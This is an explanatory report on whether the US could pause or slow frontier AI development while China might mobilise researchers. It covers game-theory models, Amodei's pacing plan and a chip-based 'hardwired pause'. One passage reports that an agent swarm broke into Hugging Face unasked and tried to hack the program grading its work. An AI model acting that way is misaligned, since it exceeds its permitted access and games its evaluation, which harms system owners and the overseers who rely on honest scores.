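# Whether a pause in frontier AI development is feasible when a rival state can mobilise researchers quickly

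## What a pause would stop, and why rival mobilisation is said to rule it out

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Few companies can build one. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have asked these companies and their governments to pause development, and in September 2026 the heads of several American companies said they too wanted a slower pace. A common objection is that a rival state would carry on, and could put so many people to work so quickly that it would soon take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on what is needed to build a frontier model and what exactly a pause would stop.

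### From research to release

Building a frontier model takes people, chips, data and electric power, in proportions that change from stage to stage. Most accounts treat chips as the most important of these. Specialised chips in data centres supply almost all "compute", the computing power used to train, test and run models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a model's quality as depending mainly on the compute used to train it, and Anthropic, in a pair of scenarios for 2028, calls compute "the most important ingredient".

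Development starts with research, in which staff think of changes to a model's design, data or training method and try them on small models before the company risks a large run. Skilled people matter more at this stage than at any other, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers in Chinese companies have less freedom to experiment because compute is short. AI systems now do part of this research themselves. When they do it well enough to produce more capable AI systems, people in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

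Pretraining comes next and usually takes longest. The model predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights") to make the next prediction slightly better. A run needs thousands of chips working together, the electricity to power them, and a great deal of raw data, but few people once it is under way. According to Qian, Chinese and American developers pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content.

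In post-training, the stage after pretraining, developers turn a model that can continue any text into one that does useful work. They show it good answers and reward it for succeeding at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. Raw web text is of little use for this, so developers build or buy specialised data and practice environments, which takes expert labour, and then use a lot of compute on the model's attempts. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining would fall from 67% to 7%. Total compute is growing, so pretraining runs may not have shrunk, but a pause that covered only pretraining would now leave out most of these companies' training.

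Before release, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model for faults and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. This testing takes time and judgement more than hardware. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

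A company can release a model by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to run. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same stock of chips as research. Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that daily demand already took most of his team's capacity, while American companies could put enormous compute into the next generation. (Inc. Russia relayed his remarks from the South China Morning Post.) Chips also need electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it can use that electricity for compute only if it has the chips.

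### Pause, pacing and release delay

A pause is a halt, for a fixed or indefinite period, to training models more capable than today's. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter asking developers to stop for six months the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Gizmodo's *Military Tech Execs Tell Congress an AI Pause Is 'Close to Impossible'* reports that a month later, witnesses from two military technology companies and the Rand Corporation, a research institute, argued against the pause before the US Senate.

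Under a halt of this sort, inference could continue in every country, as the pause supporter points out in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue from Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories would keep working, and researchers could keep having ideas, though they would have fewer large models to test them on. Critics of the 2023 letter warned that this would create a "compute overhang", in which hardware improves during the pause and every company trains on the better hardware at once when the pause ends, so that progress comes in one large jump instead of several small steps.

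Proposals for a pause also differ in length. In the 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, some participants wanted a halt until governments had set up a regulator, and some wanted a total stop with no end date. Others favoured a "surgical" pause, which the leading developers would delay until just before they could build something dangerous and then hold for as long as their lead allowed. (A lead here is the number of months a follower takes to match a capability the leader has reached.) Nobody in the debate defended a simple six-month pause, though many of them had signed a call for one.

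Pacing means slowing AI progress without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this name to a policy in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that "Progress will still seem fast". ChinaTalk suggests that pacing could mean limits on how much compute a company may use, or on its use of AI to automate AI research.

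During a release delay, training and research continue, but the developer keeps the finished model from the public for longer, usually to test it. Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, described something similar in his reply to Amodei. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

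Slower training and later release affect a rival differently, because followers learn from what leaders put out. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. They can also copy published methods, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. A release delay deprives followers of new models to learn from, but the leader's capability keeps growing in private. A pause stops that growth and eventually leaves followers with nothing new to copy.

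Any of these measures can be unilateral or mutual. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind (now part of Google) both once promised to use their lead to work on safety when the time came. A company that kept such a promise by halting its training, whatever its competitors did, would be pausing unilaterally. PauseAI, the largest campaign group of its kind, asks for a mutual pause under an international treaty, which it says "also needs to be signed by China".

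### The mobilisation argument

China is the rival usually meant because no other country is close to the United States in AI. The Los Angeles Times, in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), calls it "the only major competitor in the field", and RAND, in *Full Stack* (2025), expected it to remain at least a close second to the United States. American talk of a race goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

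The journalist Derek Thompson often hears an everyday form of the objection, which he summarises in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026): America must slow down before it builds something beyond human control; it cannot unless China does; China won't; so America can't. This argument assumes only that China will continue what it is already doing.

The mobilisation argument, in its strong form, adds that a rival state would react to a pause by assigning tens of thousands of people to AI within weeks, and would take the lead before the pausing side could respond. Nobody in particular makes this version of the argument, which sharpens claims that people make more loosely. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has come nearest to it. entropytown's *Jensen Huang's Stark Warning* (2025) quotes him as saying that China has "one million people working on this 24/7",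 but it is a second-hand account of a private dinner in Taipei and so weak evidence for his exact words. If he did say it, he was describing people already at work, not people whom a government could move next month. Dossier's *China Is A Worthy and Capable AI Rival*, an opinion piece, repeats the million as fact. Huang has also said that the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend", as reported by Paoli (2025) in *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, but he was talking about construction.

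Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The rival will not stop.
2. It can assign tens of thousands of people to frontier AI within weeks.
3. Those people turn into frontier capability quickly.
4. The pausing side would notice too late, or could not respond.
5. Falling behind is worse than the danger that the pause reduces.

These five premises imply that a state that cares about its own safety should not pause. People who make this argument seldom state all of them, and each premise relies on a different kind of evidence.

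Those who argue that China will not stop can point to current attitudes there. Hajdari (2026) wrote in July that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down. When the American executives called for pacing in September, several Chinese engineers objected in public. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) quotes Zhang Xuanming of Alibaba's Qwen team, who wrote that people who already have resources can bear a pause but those still building their careers cannot.

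The claim about tens of thousands of people relies on the Chinese state's reputation for crash programmes, which concentrate staff and money on one technical goal under a deadline. Xi Jinping encourages that reputation. On a visit to a technology park outside Beijing, he told researchers and officials to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by The New York Times.

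Whether new researchers would increase a state's AI capability depends on the stages of model development and on how far people can substitute for chips. Whether the other side would notice depends on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check on one another, and on breakout time, the time between deciding to break a pause and gaining a strategically important capability.

The last premise is a judgement about stakes. President Trump put it bluntly in September 2026 when he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* supports this judgement by arguing that if the side with the better model can break into any system that a weaker model defends, a large and lasting lead could upset the balance of power, and nothing like mutual nuclear deterrence would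 hold the leader back.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises lean on one another. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops. A rival that keeps its ordinary speed draws level after L months. *Pause For Thought* uses this reasoning for the surgical pause: if China is two years behind, the West can stop for 1.9999 years and still be first. Now let the rival mobilise. It needs m months to get its new people working, and from then on it moves s times as fast. It draws level after

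m + (L − m) / s months.

Taking, for illustration, a lead of 24 months, one month to mobilise and a doubling of speed, the safe length of the pause is 12.5 months, so the surge cuts it by nearly half. If the extra people add nothing, s is 1 and the safe length stays at 24 months, however fast the state assembles them. If they double the speed but take 18 months to assemble, it falls only to 21 months. The argument therefore depends on both assembling people quickly and converting their work quickly into capability.

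The argument against a pause also depends on the other three premises. If the rival stops too, there is no surge. If the pausing side spots the surge in the third month and can restart, it resumes work while still ahead, though with a smaller lead and against a faster opponent. And someone who thinks the danger from unpaused AI is worse than coming second can accept all the claims about China and still want the pause.

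Rejecting the surge does not show that a pause is safe, however. Thompson's four-line version of the argument still holds without the surge, provided the pause lasts longer than the lead. Amodei accepts that limit for his own proposal. He says democracies can slow down by as much as their lead, but if they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

The argument changes depending on who has agreed to stop. If the United States pauses alone, China has promised nothing, so "will not stop" means only that it carries on as before. China need not hide a surge, so one would be comparatively easy to notice, but the United States might not be able to restart its training runs in time. The speed of mobilisation matters a great deal because it determines how long the United States can safely wait.

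A mutual pause would require China to stop too, so the objector has to predict that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. To cheat, it would have to gather thousands of people and find them chips without the other party noticing. The objection then depends mostly on whether the other party would notice. In the 2023 Senate hearing Jason Matheny, Rand's president, doubted that anyone could broker a pause that was "actually verifiable". *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises the confusion between a mutual pause and a unilateral one. Its supporter of a pause keeps proposing a treaty with inspections on both sides, and its opponent keeps replying that America cannot possibly pause on its own.

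## The case that a slowdown hands the lead to a rival

American officials make this case most often, usually in a sentence or two. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Two days earlier he had told CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). In ANI's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, Vance says China is running a "long-term AI race" against the United States. Industry figures and commentators have supplied much of the reasoning behind these remarks.

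### What supporters of the case claim

The best-supported part of the case is that China would carry on. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back over "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed the American appeals as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. But Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, and he was responding to American executives who wanted a slower pace. Nobody had offered China a treaty under which both countries would stop, so his remarks are better evidence of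 what China would do if America paused alone than of how it would respond to such an offer.

Those who think China could surge point to what it has built. Fortune's *Is China about to win the AI race* (2025) credits the country with carrying out large projects quickly and in a coordinated way, helped by a government that is very active in the economy. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent and a former OpenAI researcher, said the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years, and cited how quickly Chinese firms came to lead in electric cars. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that he also named obstacles, including advanced chipmaking and too little basic research. Both accounts concern industries that grew over years, so they offer little evidence that China could surge within weeks.

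The case also depends on a pause being hard to reverse, because a country that could catch up again would lose little by trying one. Supporters rarely say this explicitly. They come closest in the belief, which Transformer traces to Washington under President Biden, that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would gain irreversible dominance. If so, a country could never make up a few months lost at the wrong moment. A pause might also be hard to reverse because staff could leave a company that had stopped, investors could withdraw, and Congress would need time to repeal a law. But the chips and the existing models would still be there, which should make restarting much quicker than starting from nothing.

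Supporters of the case and many of the people they oppose agree that coming second would be dangerous. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest single risk of AI, and Amodei himself writes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that Trump goes further, saying that winning would help to address the technology's risks, which would make racing a way to improve safety. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues more concretely that hackers already use AI, so no sane leader would give up advanced tools for cyberdefence in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker.

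Some of these people also hold views that are hard to reconcile with the case. Johnson also said that if companies "want to slow it down, they should", and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, told Amodei much the same, according to The Straits Times. Yet if the leading American companies all slowed down by choice, China would gain exactly as much ground as it would under a law. Johnson and Sacks seem to object partly to the compulsion. Trump refuses to slow down "because we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). But a large lead would allow the US to pause briefly and stay ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

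### Continue or pause

A small model shows when continuing is the better choice. Suppose the United States and China each choose to continue or pause, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

| | China pauses | China continues |
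|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each state most wants to continue while the other pauses, followed by a mutual pause, then a race, and last to pause alone. If these outcomes are scored 4, 3, 1 and 0, the United States does better by continuing whether China pauses (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for China, so they race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain the other would pause would still do better by continuing. Trump seems to rank the outcomes this way. He says that whoever wins AI wins, and that a country in the lead does not open up its work to the other.

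Now suppose both states think frontier AI is dangerous enough that they would rather stop together than lead alone:

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each side now does best to pause if the other pauses, but still does best to continue if the other continues. A mutual pause is therefore stable, but neither side will pause first unless it expects the other to follow. If p is the probability that China pauses, the United States gets 4p on average by pausing and 3p + (1 − p) by continuing, so it should pause if p is above one half. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down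 too".

The two tables differ only in whether the states prefer leading alone or stopping together, which depends mostly on how dangerous they think the technology is. Someone who fears it enough might prefer stopping alone to racing, because they expect a single developer with no close rival to take more care. Pausing can then be the better choice for them whatever China does.

China may not rank the outcomes as America does, either. RAND found that debate in Beijing dealt with industrial and economic uses of AI, while debate in Washington sometimes turned to a race to AGI. Transformer makes the same point, and notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI. This weakens the claim that China is racing for a decisive lead, but it does not make China more likely to pause. A government that thinks of AI as something like electricity would expect a pause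 to reduce growth and prevent little harm, and might continue development whatever America did.

Fast mobilisation changes the numbers in both tables. A state that can put tens of thousands of useful people to work while the other stands still gains more by continuing alone, and the state that stopped loses more. In the stag hunt, the confidence a state needs before it pauses is

C / (C + B),

where C is how much worse it is to stop alone than to race, and B is how much better it is to stop together than to lead alone. In the second table both are 1, which gives 50%. Suppose the prospect of a surge lowers the value of stopping alone from 0 to −2 and raises the value of leading alone from 3 to 3.5. C is then 3, B is 0.5, and the state must be about 86% sure that its rival will pause. If leading alone comes to be worth more than 4, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma and no degree of confidence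 is enough.

The objectors are right that the mere possibility of a surge can wreck an agreement that both sides want. Whether it does depends, like the safe length of a pause, on how quickly a surge would produce capability and how soon the pausing side could restart. China would also have to consider what American companies, with many more chips, could do during a Chinese pause.

### Racing to the Precipice

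States and companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

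The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and if this exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ, because a team gains less by cutting safety when capability counts for more.

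Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

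The researchers were surprised to find that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are always at least as safe as teams that know more, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. The other patterns have exceptions. When skill and enmity both matter little, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

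The case where everyone knows everything comes closest to the mobilisation argument. The leader's safety is then its margin over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a leader with a margin of 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the second team mobilises and cuts the margin to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. A rival that can mobilise quickly thus makes a pause harder to agree on, but it also makes the race more dangerous for a leader that never pauses. At the same e, a leader with a margin of 1 or more can take every precaution and still win, which fits Amodei's view that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

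The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ and e. The model also assumes that the first team takes the whole prize, which is the point in dispute, and that no team can stop. But the pressure it describes also exists in ordinary business. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries or merging projects to reduce enmity. They add that secrecy can lower the risk in the model but can also stop teams from building the trust that an agreement needs.

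### The record of the non-proliferation treaty

A treaty is the obvious remedy if both sides would gain from stopping together. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Free Beacon replies that the original treaty failed. Five recognised states had the bomb when it was ratified, four more have acquired it since, and South Korea and Japan now discuss nuclear weapons openly. Free Beacon argues that the treaty did little and that most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them.

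Defenders of the treaty compare the outcome with what people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s an American president might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. More than sixty years later there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty took effect in 1970. North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving. Nearly all the countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept that promise. This record doesn't show why they kept it, and Free Beacon may be right that American protection deserves much of the credit. If so, an AI treaty would need to offer something similar to make holding back worthwhile, and American protection could hardly serve that purpose for China, whose rival is the United States.

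Whatever the treaty's record, the comparison is also weak because the treaty let the five recognised nuclear states keep their weapons and asked all other states not to acquire them. A mutual pause on AI would bind the two leaders themselves, which makes it more like the later agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals. Free Beacon ends by warning that "Unilateral disarmament does not work", but it is responding to a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, not to a proposal for a mutual pause.

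### Who gains from talk of a race

Critics say that companies promote the race with China because they profit from it. Transformer has collected evidence for this. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill to require safety testing would let China take the lead. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China while winning military contracts. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* adds the case of Kevin O'Leary, who told television viewers that stopping the construction of data centres would let China take over, while residents of a Utah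 county were opposing one he planned to build there.

Most of this is good evidence of motive, which is a reason to check what these people say about China but does not show that they are wrong. Transformer itself allows that some of them have legitimate concerns. The other side has interests too, and disqualifying speakers for having an interest would exclude nearly everyone in the debate. Vance suspects a "Trojan horse" in the companies' requests for regulation, and Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals. Trump has claimed that China alone is happy about opposition to AI and data centres, according to KJLH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. In the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the argument want to contain China. Transformer discloses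 that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Transformer also found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute, as a state project to build AGI would require. RAND describes a national network for pooling computing resources, but sharing capacity among users is far from directing it at one goal. Transformer's finding is evidence against the claim that China is already running a crash programme, but weaker evidence of what China would do after an American pause.

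Talk of a race can also intensify it. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed out that the American government had declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its new AI plan. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In a stag hunt, each side pauses only if it expects the other to, and such declarations lower that expectation on both sides.

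## The case that a slowdown is possible, alone or by agreement

Some people who think a slowdown is possible say the leading country can slow down without its rival, so long as it gives up no more than its lead. Others say that rivals can stop together if each can check on the other. Someone who accepts one claim may well reject the other. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down without China, opposes a pause, and a recent plan for a ten-year pause covers only the case in which China joins.

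### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei did not support the 2023 calls for a pause. He writes that nobody knew what to do with the extra time, because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. In his view, studying them for signs of future danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much better subjects, and that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

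Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that the time a slowdown would provide was now urgently needed. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

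His September plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that he wants an exemption from competition law for the second step and divides coordination with China into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

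A leader that slows down can delay its work by as much in total as one that stops, but over a longer period, before its rival catches up. If it is 12 months ahead and works at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after 24 months. In that time the leader makes 12 months of progress instead of 24, a delay of 12 months.

But if the rival surges and doubles its speed while the leader works at half speed, the rival catches up after eight months, and the leader has gained a delay of only four months. Even without a surge, the American lead may be too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six or seven months, so a delay that long would require a longer lead or slower progress in China. ChinaTalk expects Chinese progress to slow somewhat, because Chinese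 companies would have less to copy.

This is why Amodei combines pacing with export controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". The controls would lengthen the lead and make a surge of new researchers less useful, since those researchers would have few chips to work with. Anthropic attributes part of democracies' current lead in compute to existing controls.

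Amodei accepts two of the mobilisation argument's five premises: that China will not stop of its own accord, and that falling behind would be worse than the danger a full pause would reduce. His plan does not depend on how fast China could assemble researchers, but it does assume that they would not quickly produce frontier capability. The plan also weakens the premise that the leader could not respond in time, because a company that has slowed down still has its staff and training runs in place and can speed up again more easily than one that has stopped.

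### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the second step of his plan into an outline for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), along with their own monitoring and security, whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and not only at release. They would also report serious incidents.
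2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators employee-like access, much as banks do for some of their supervisors.
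4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no figures, and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency.

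The waiting period is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. Ten models then take just under 12 months. If each model had to wait 90 days before starting on its successor, the nine waits would bring the total to about 39 months. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the waits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei says even that is enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

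None of these rules would bind a Chinese company. The waiting period would set American companies back most if AI came to do most of the research, because a Chinese company could put its newest model to work at once while its American competitors waited. A rival could in effect mobilise researchers by running more copies of a model, which requires chips. Amodei therefore wants the law to come with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres abroad.

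Domestic critics object that the rules would protect the companies that wrote them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could bear the cost and new competitors would never get started. Exempting smaller companies would partly address this objection, but a company would still face the full cost when it reached the frontier, just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic.

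Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI offers great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason concerns China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, he and supporters of a mutual pause disagree mainly about whether China would join and keep its word. If not, China is not his decisive reason, and no system of inspection would change his mind. Amodei's September plan makes his position harder to read, because it put a full pause at the top of the ladder of possible agreements with China.

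### Whether widening the lead speeds up the race

The New Indian Express finds a contradiction in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It relies on a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter. The model has four variables: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on these variables, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but each fears the other won't (as in a stag hunt), or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

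The New Indian Express places Amodei's proposal in the last of these situations. It reports that in the model the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would do more for an agreement than export controls. Chip controls can still give the leader time, because a follower that wants to sprint but lacks the chips is less of a threat than one that has them.

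They might also make China try harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy would have reason to spend more and take more risks. China's state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, already calls the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

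It is hard to tell how much of China's effort is a response to the controls. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips in order to develop its own industry, even though Trump has been open to selling them. China seems to want its own chips whether or not America will sell to it, so relaxing the controls might do little to slow that work. Relaxing them would still give Chinese companies more compute if Beijing changed its mind.

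In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think a longer US lead would help diplomacy by giving the country more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the government to prepare for it by developing verification technology and deciding in advance how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. Past that threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer.

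A country can use leverage to get an agreement only if it is willing to give up some of that leverage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that to get a mutual deal, the United States should threaten to sharply restrict trade. The threat can work if the United States withdraws it once China agrees, but China has no reason to sign if the United States will keep its lead as large as possible whatever China does.

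### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". It would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips the world makes. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. They and a third co-author, the economist Barry Eichengreen, also defended it in an opinion article in Mint.

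The plan starts by ending production of chips that can train frontier models. This is possible because few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML in turn depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip, and that only a handful of companies supply the chip's high-bandwidth memory. It concludes that governments could halt production altogether if they had to, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex.

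Factories would switch to inference-only chips. Training a model requires a chip to run each example forwards through the model to get an answer, then backwards to work out how each weight should change, and to store the new weights, while running a finished model requires only the forward pass. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could make it run only models that had passed safety standards. In one design, the manufacturer builds an approved model's weights into the circuit itself. Such chips already exist, but they have limited appeal while better models keep arriving. A pause would remove that drawback, and people could keep using AI during it.

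Limiting inference-only chips to approved models closes an important loophole. During post-training, a model attempts tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. If inference-only chips could run any model, a cheat could use them for the attempts and adjust the weights on a small hidden stock of older chips. Chips that held one fixed model would be of little use for this, because the first adjustment would produce a different model.

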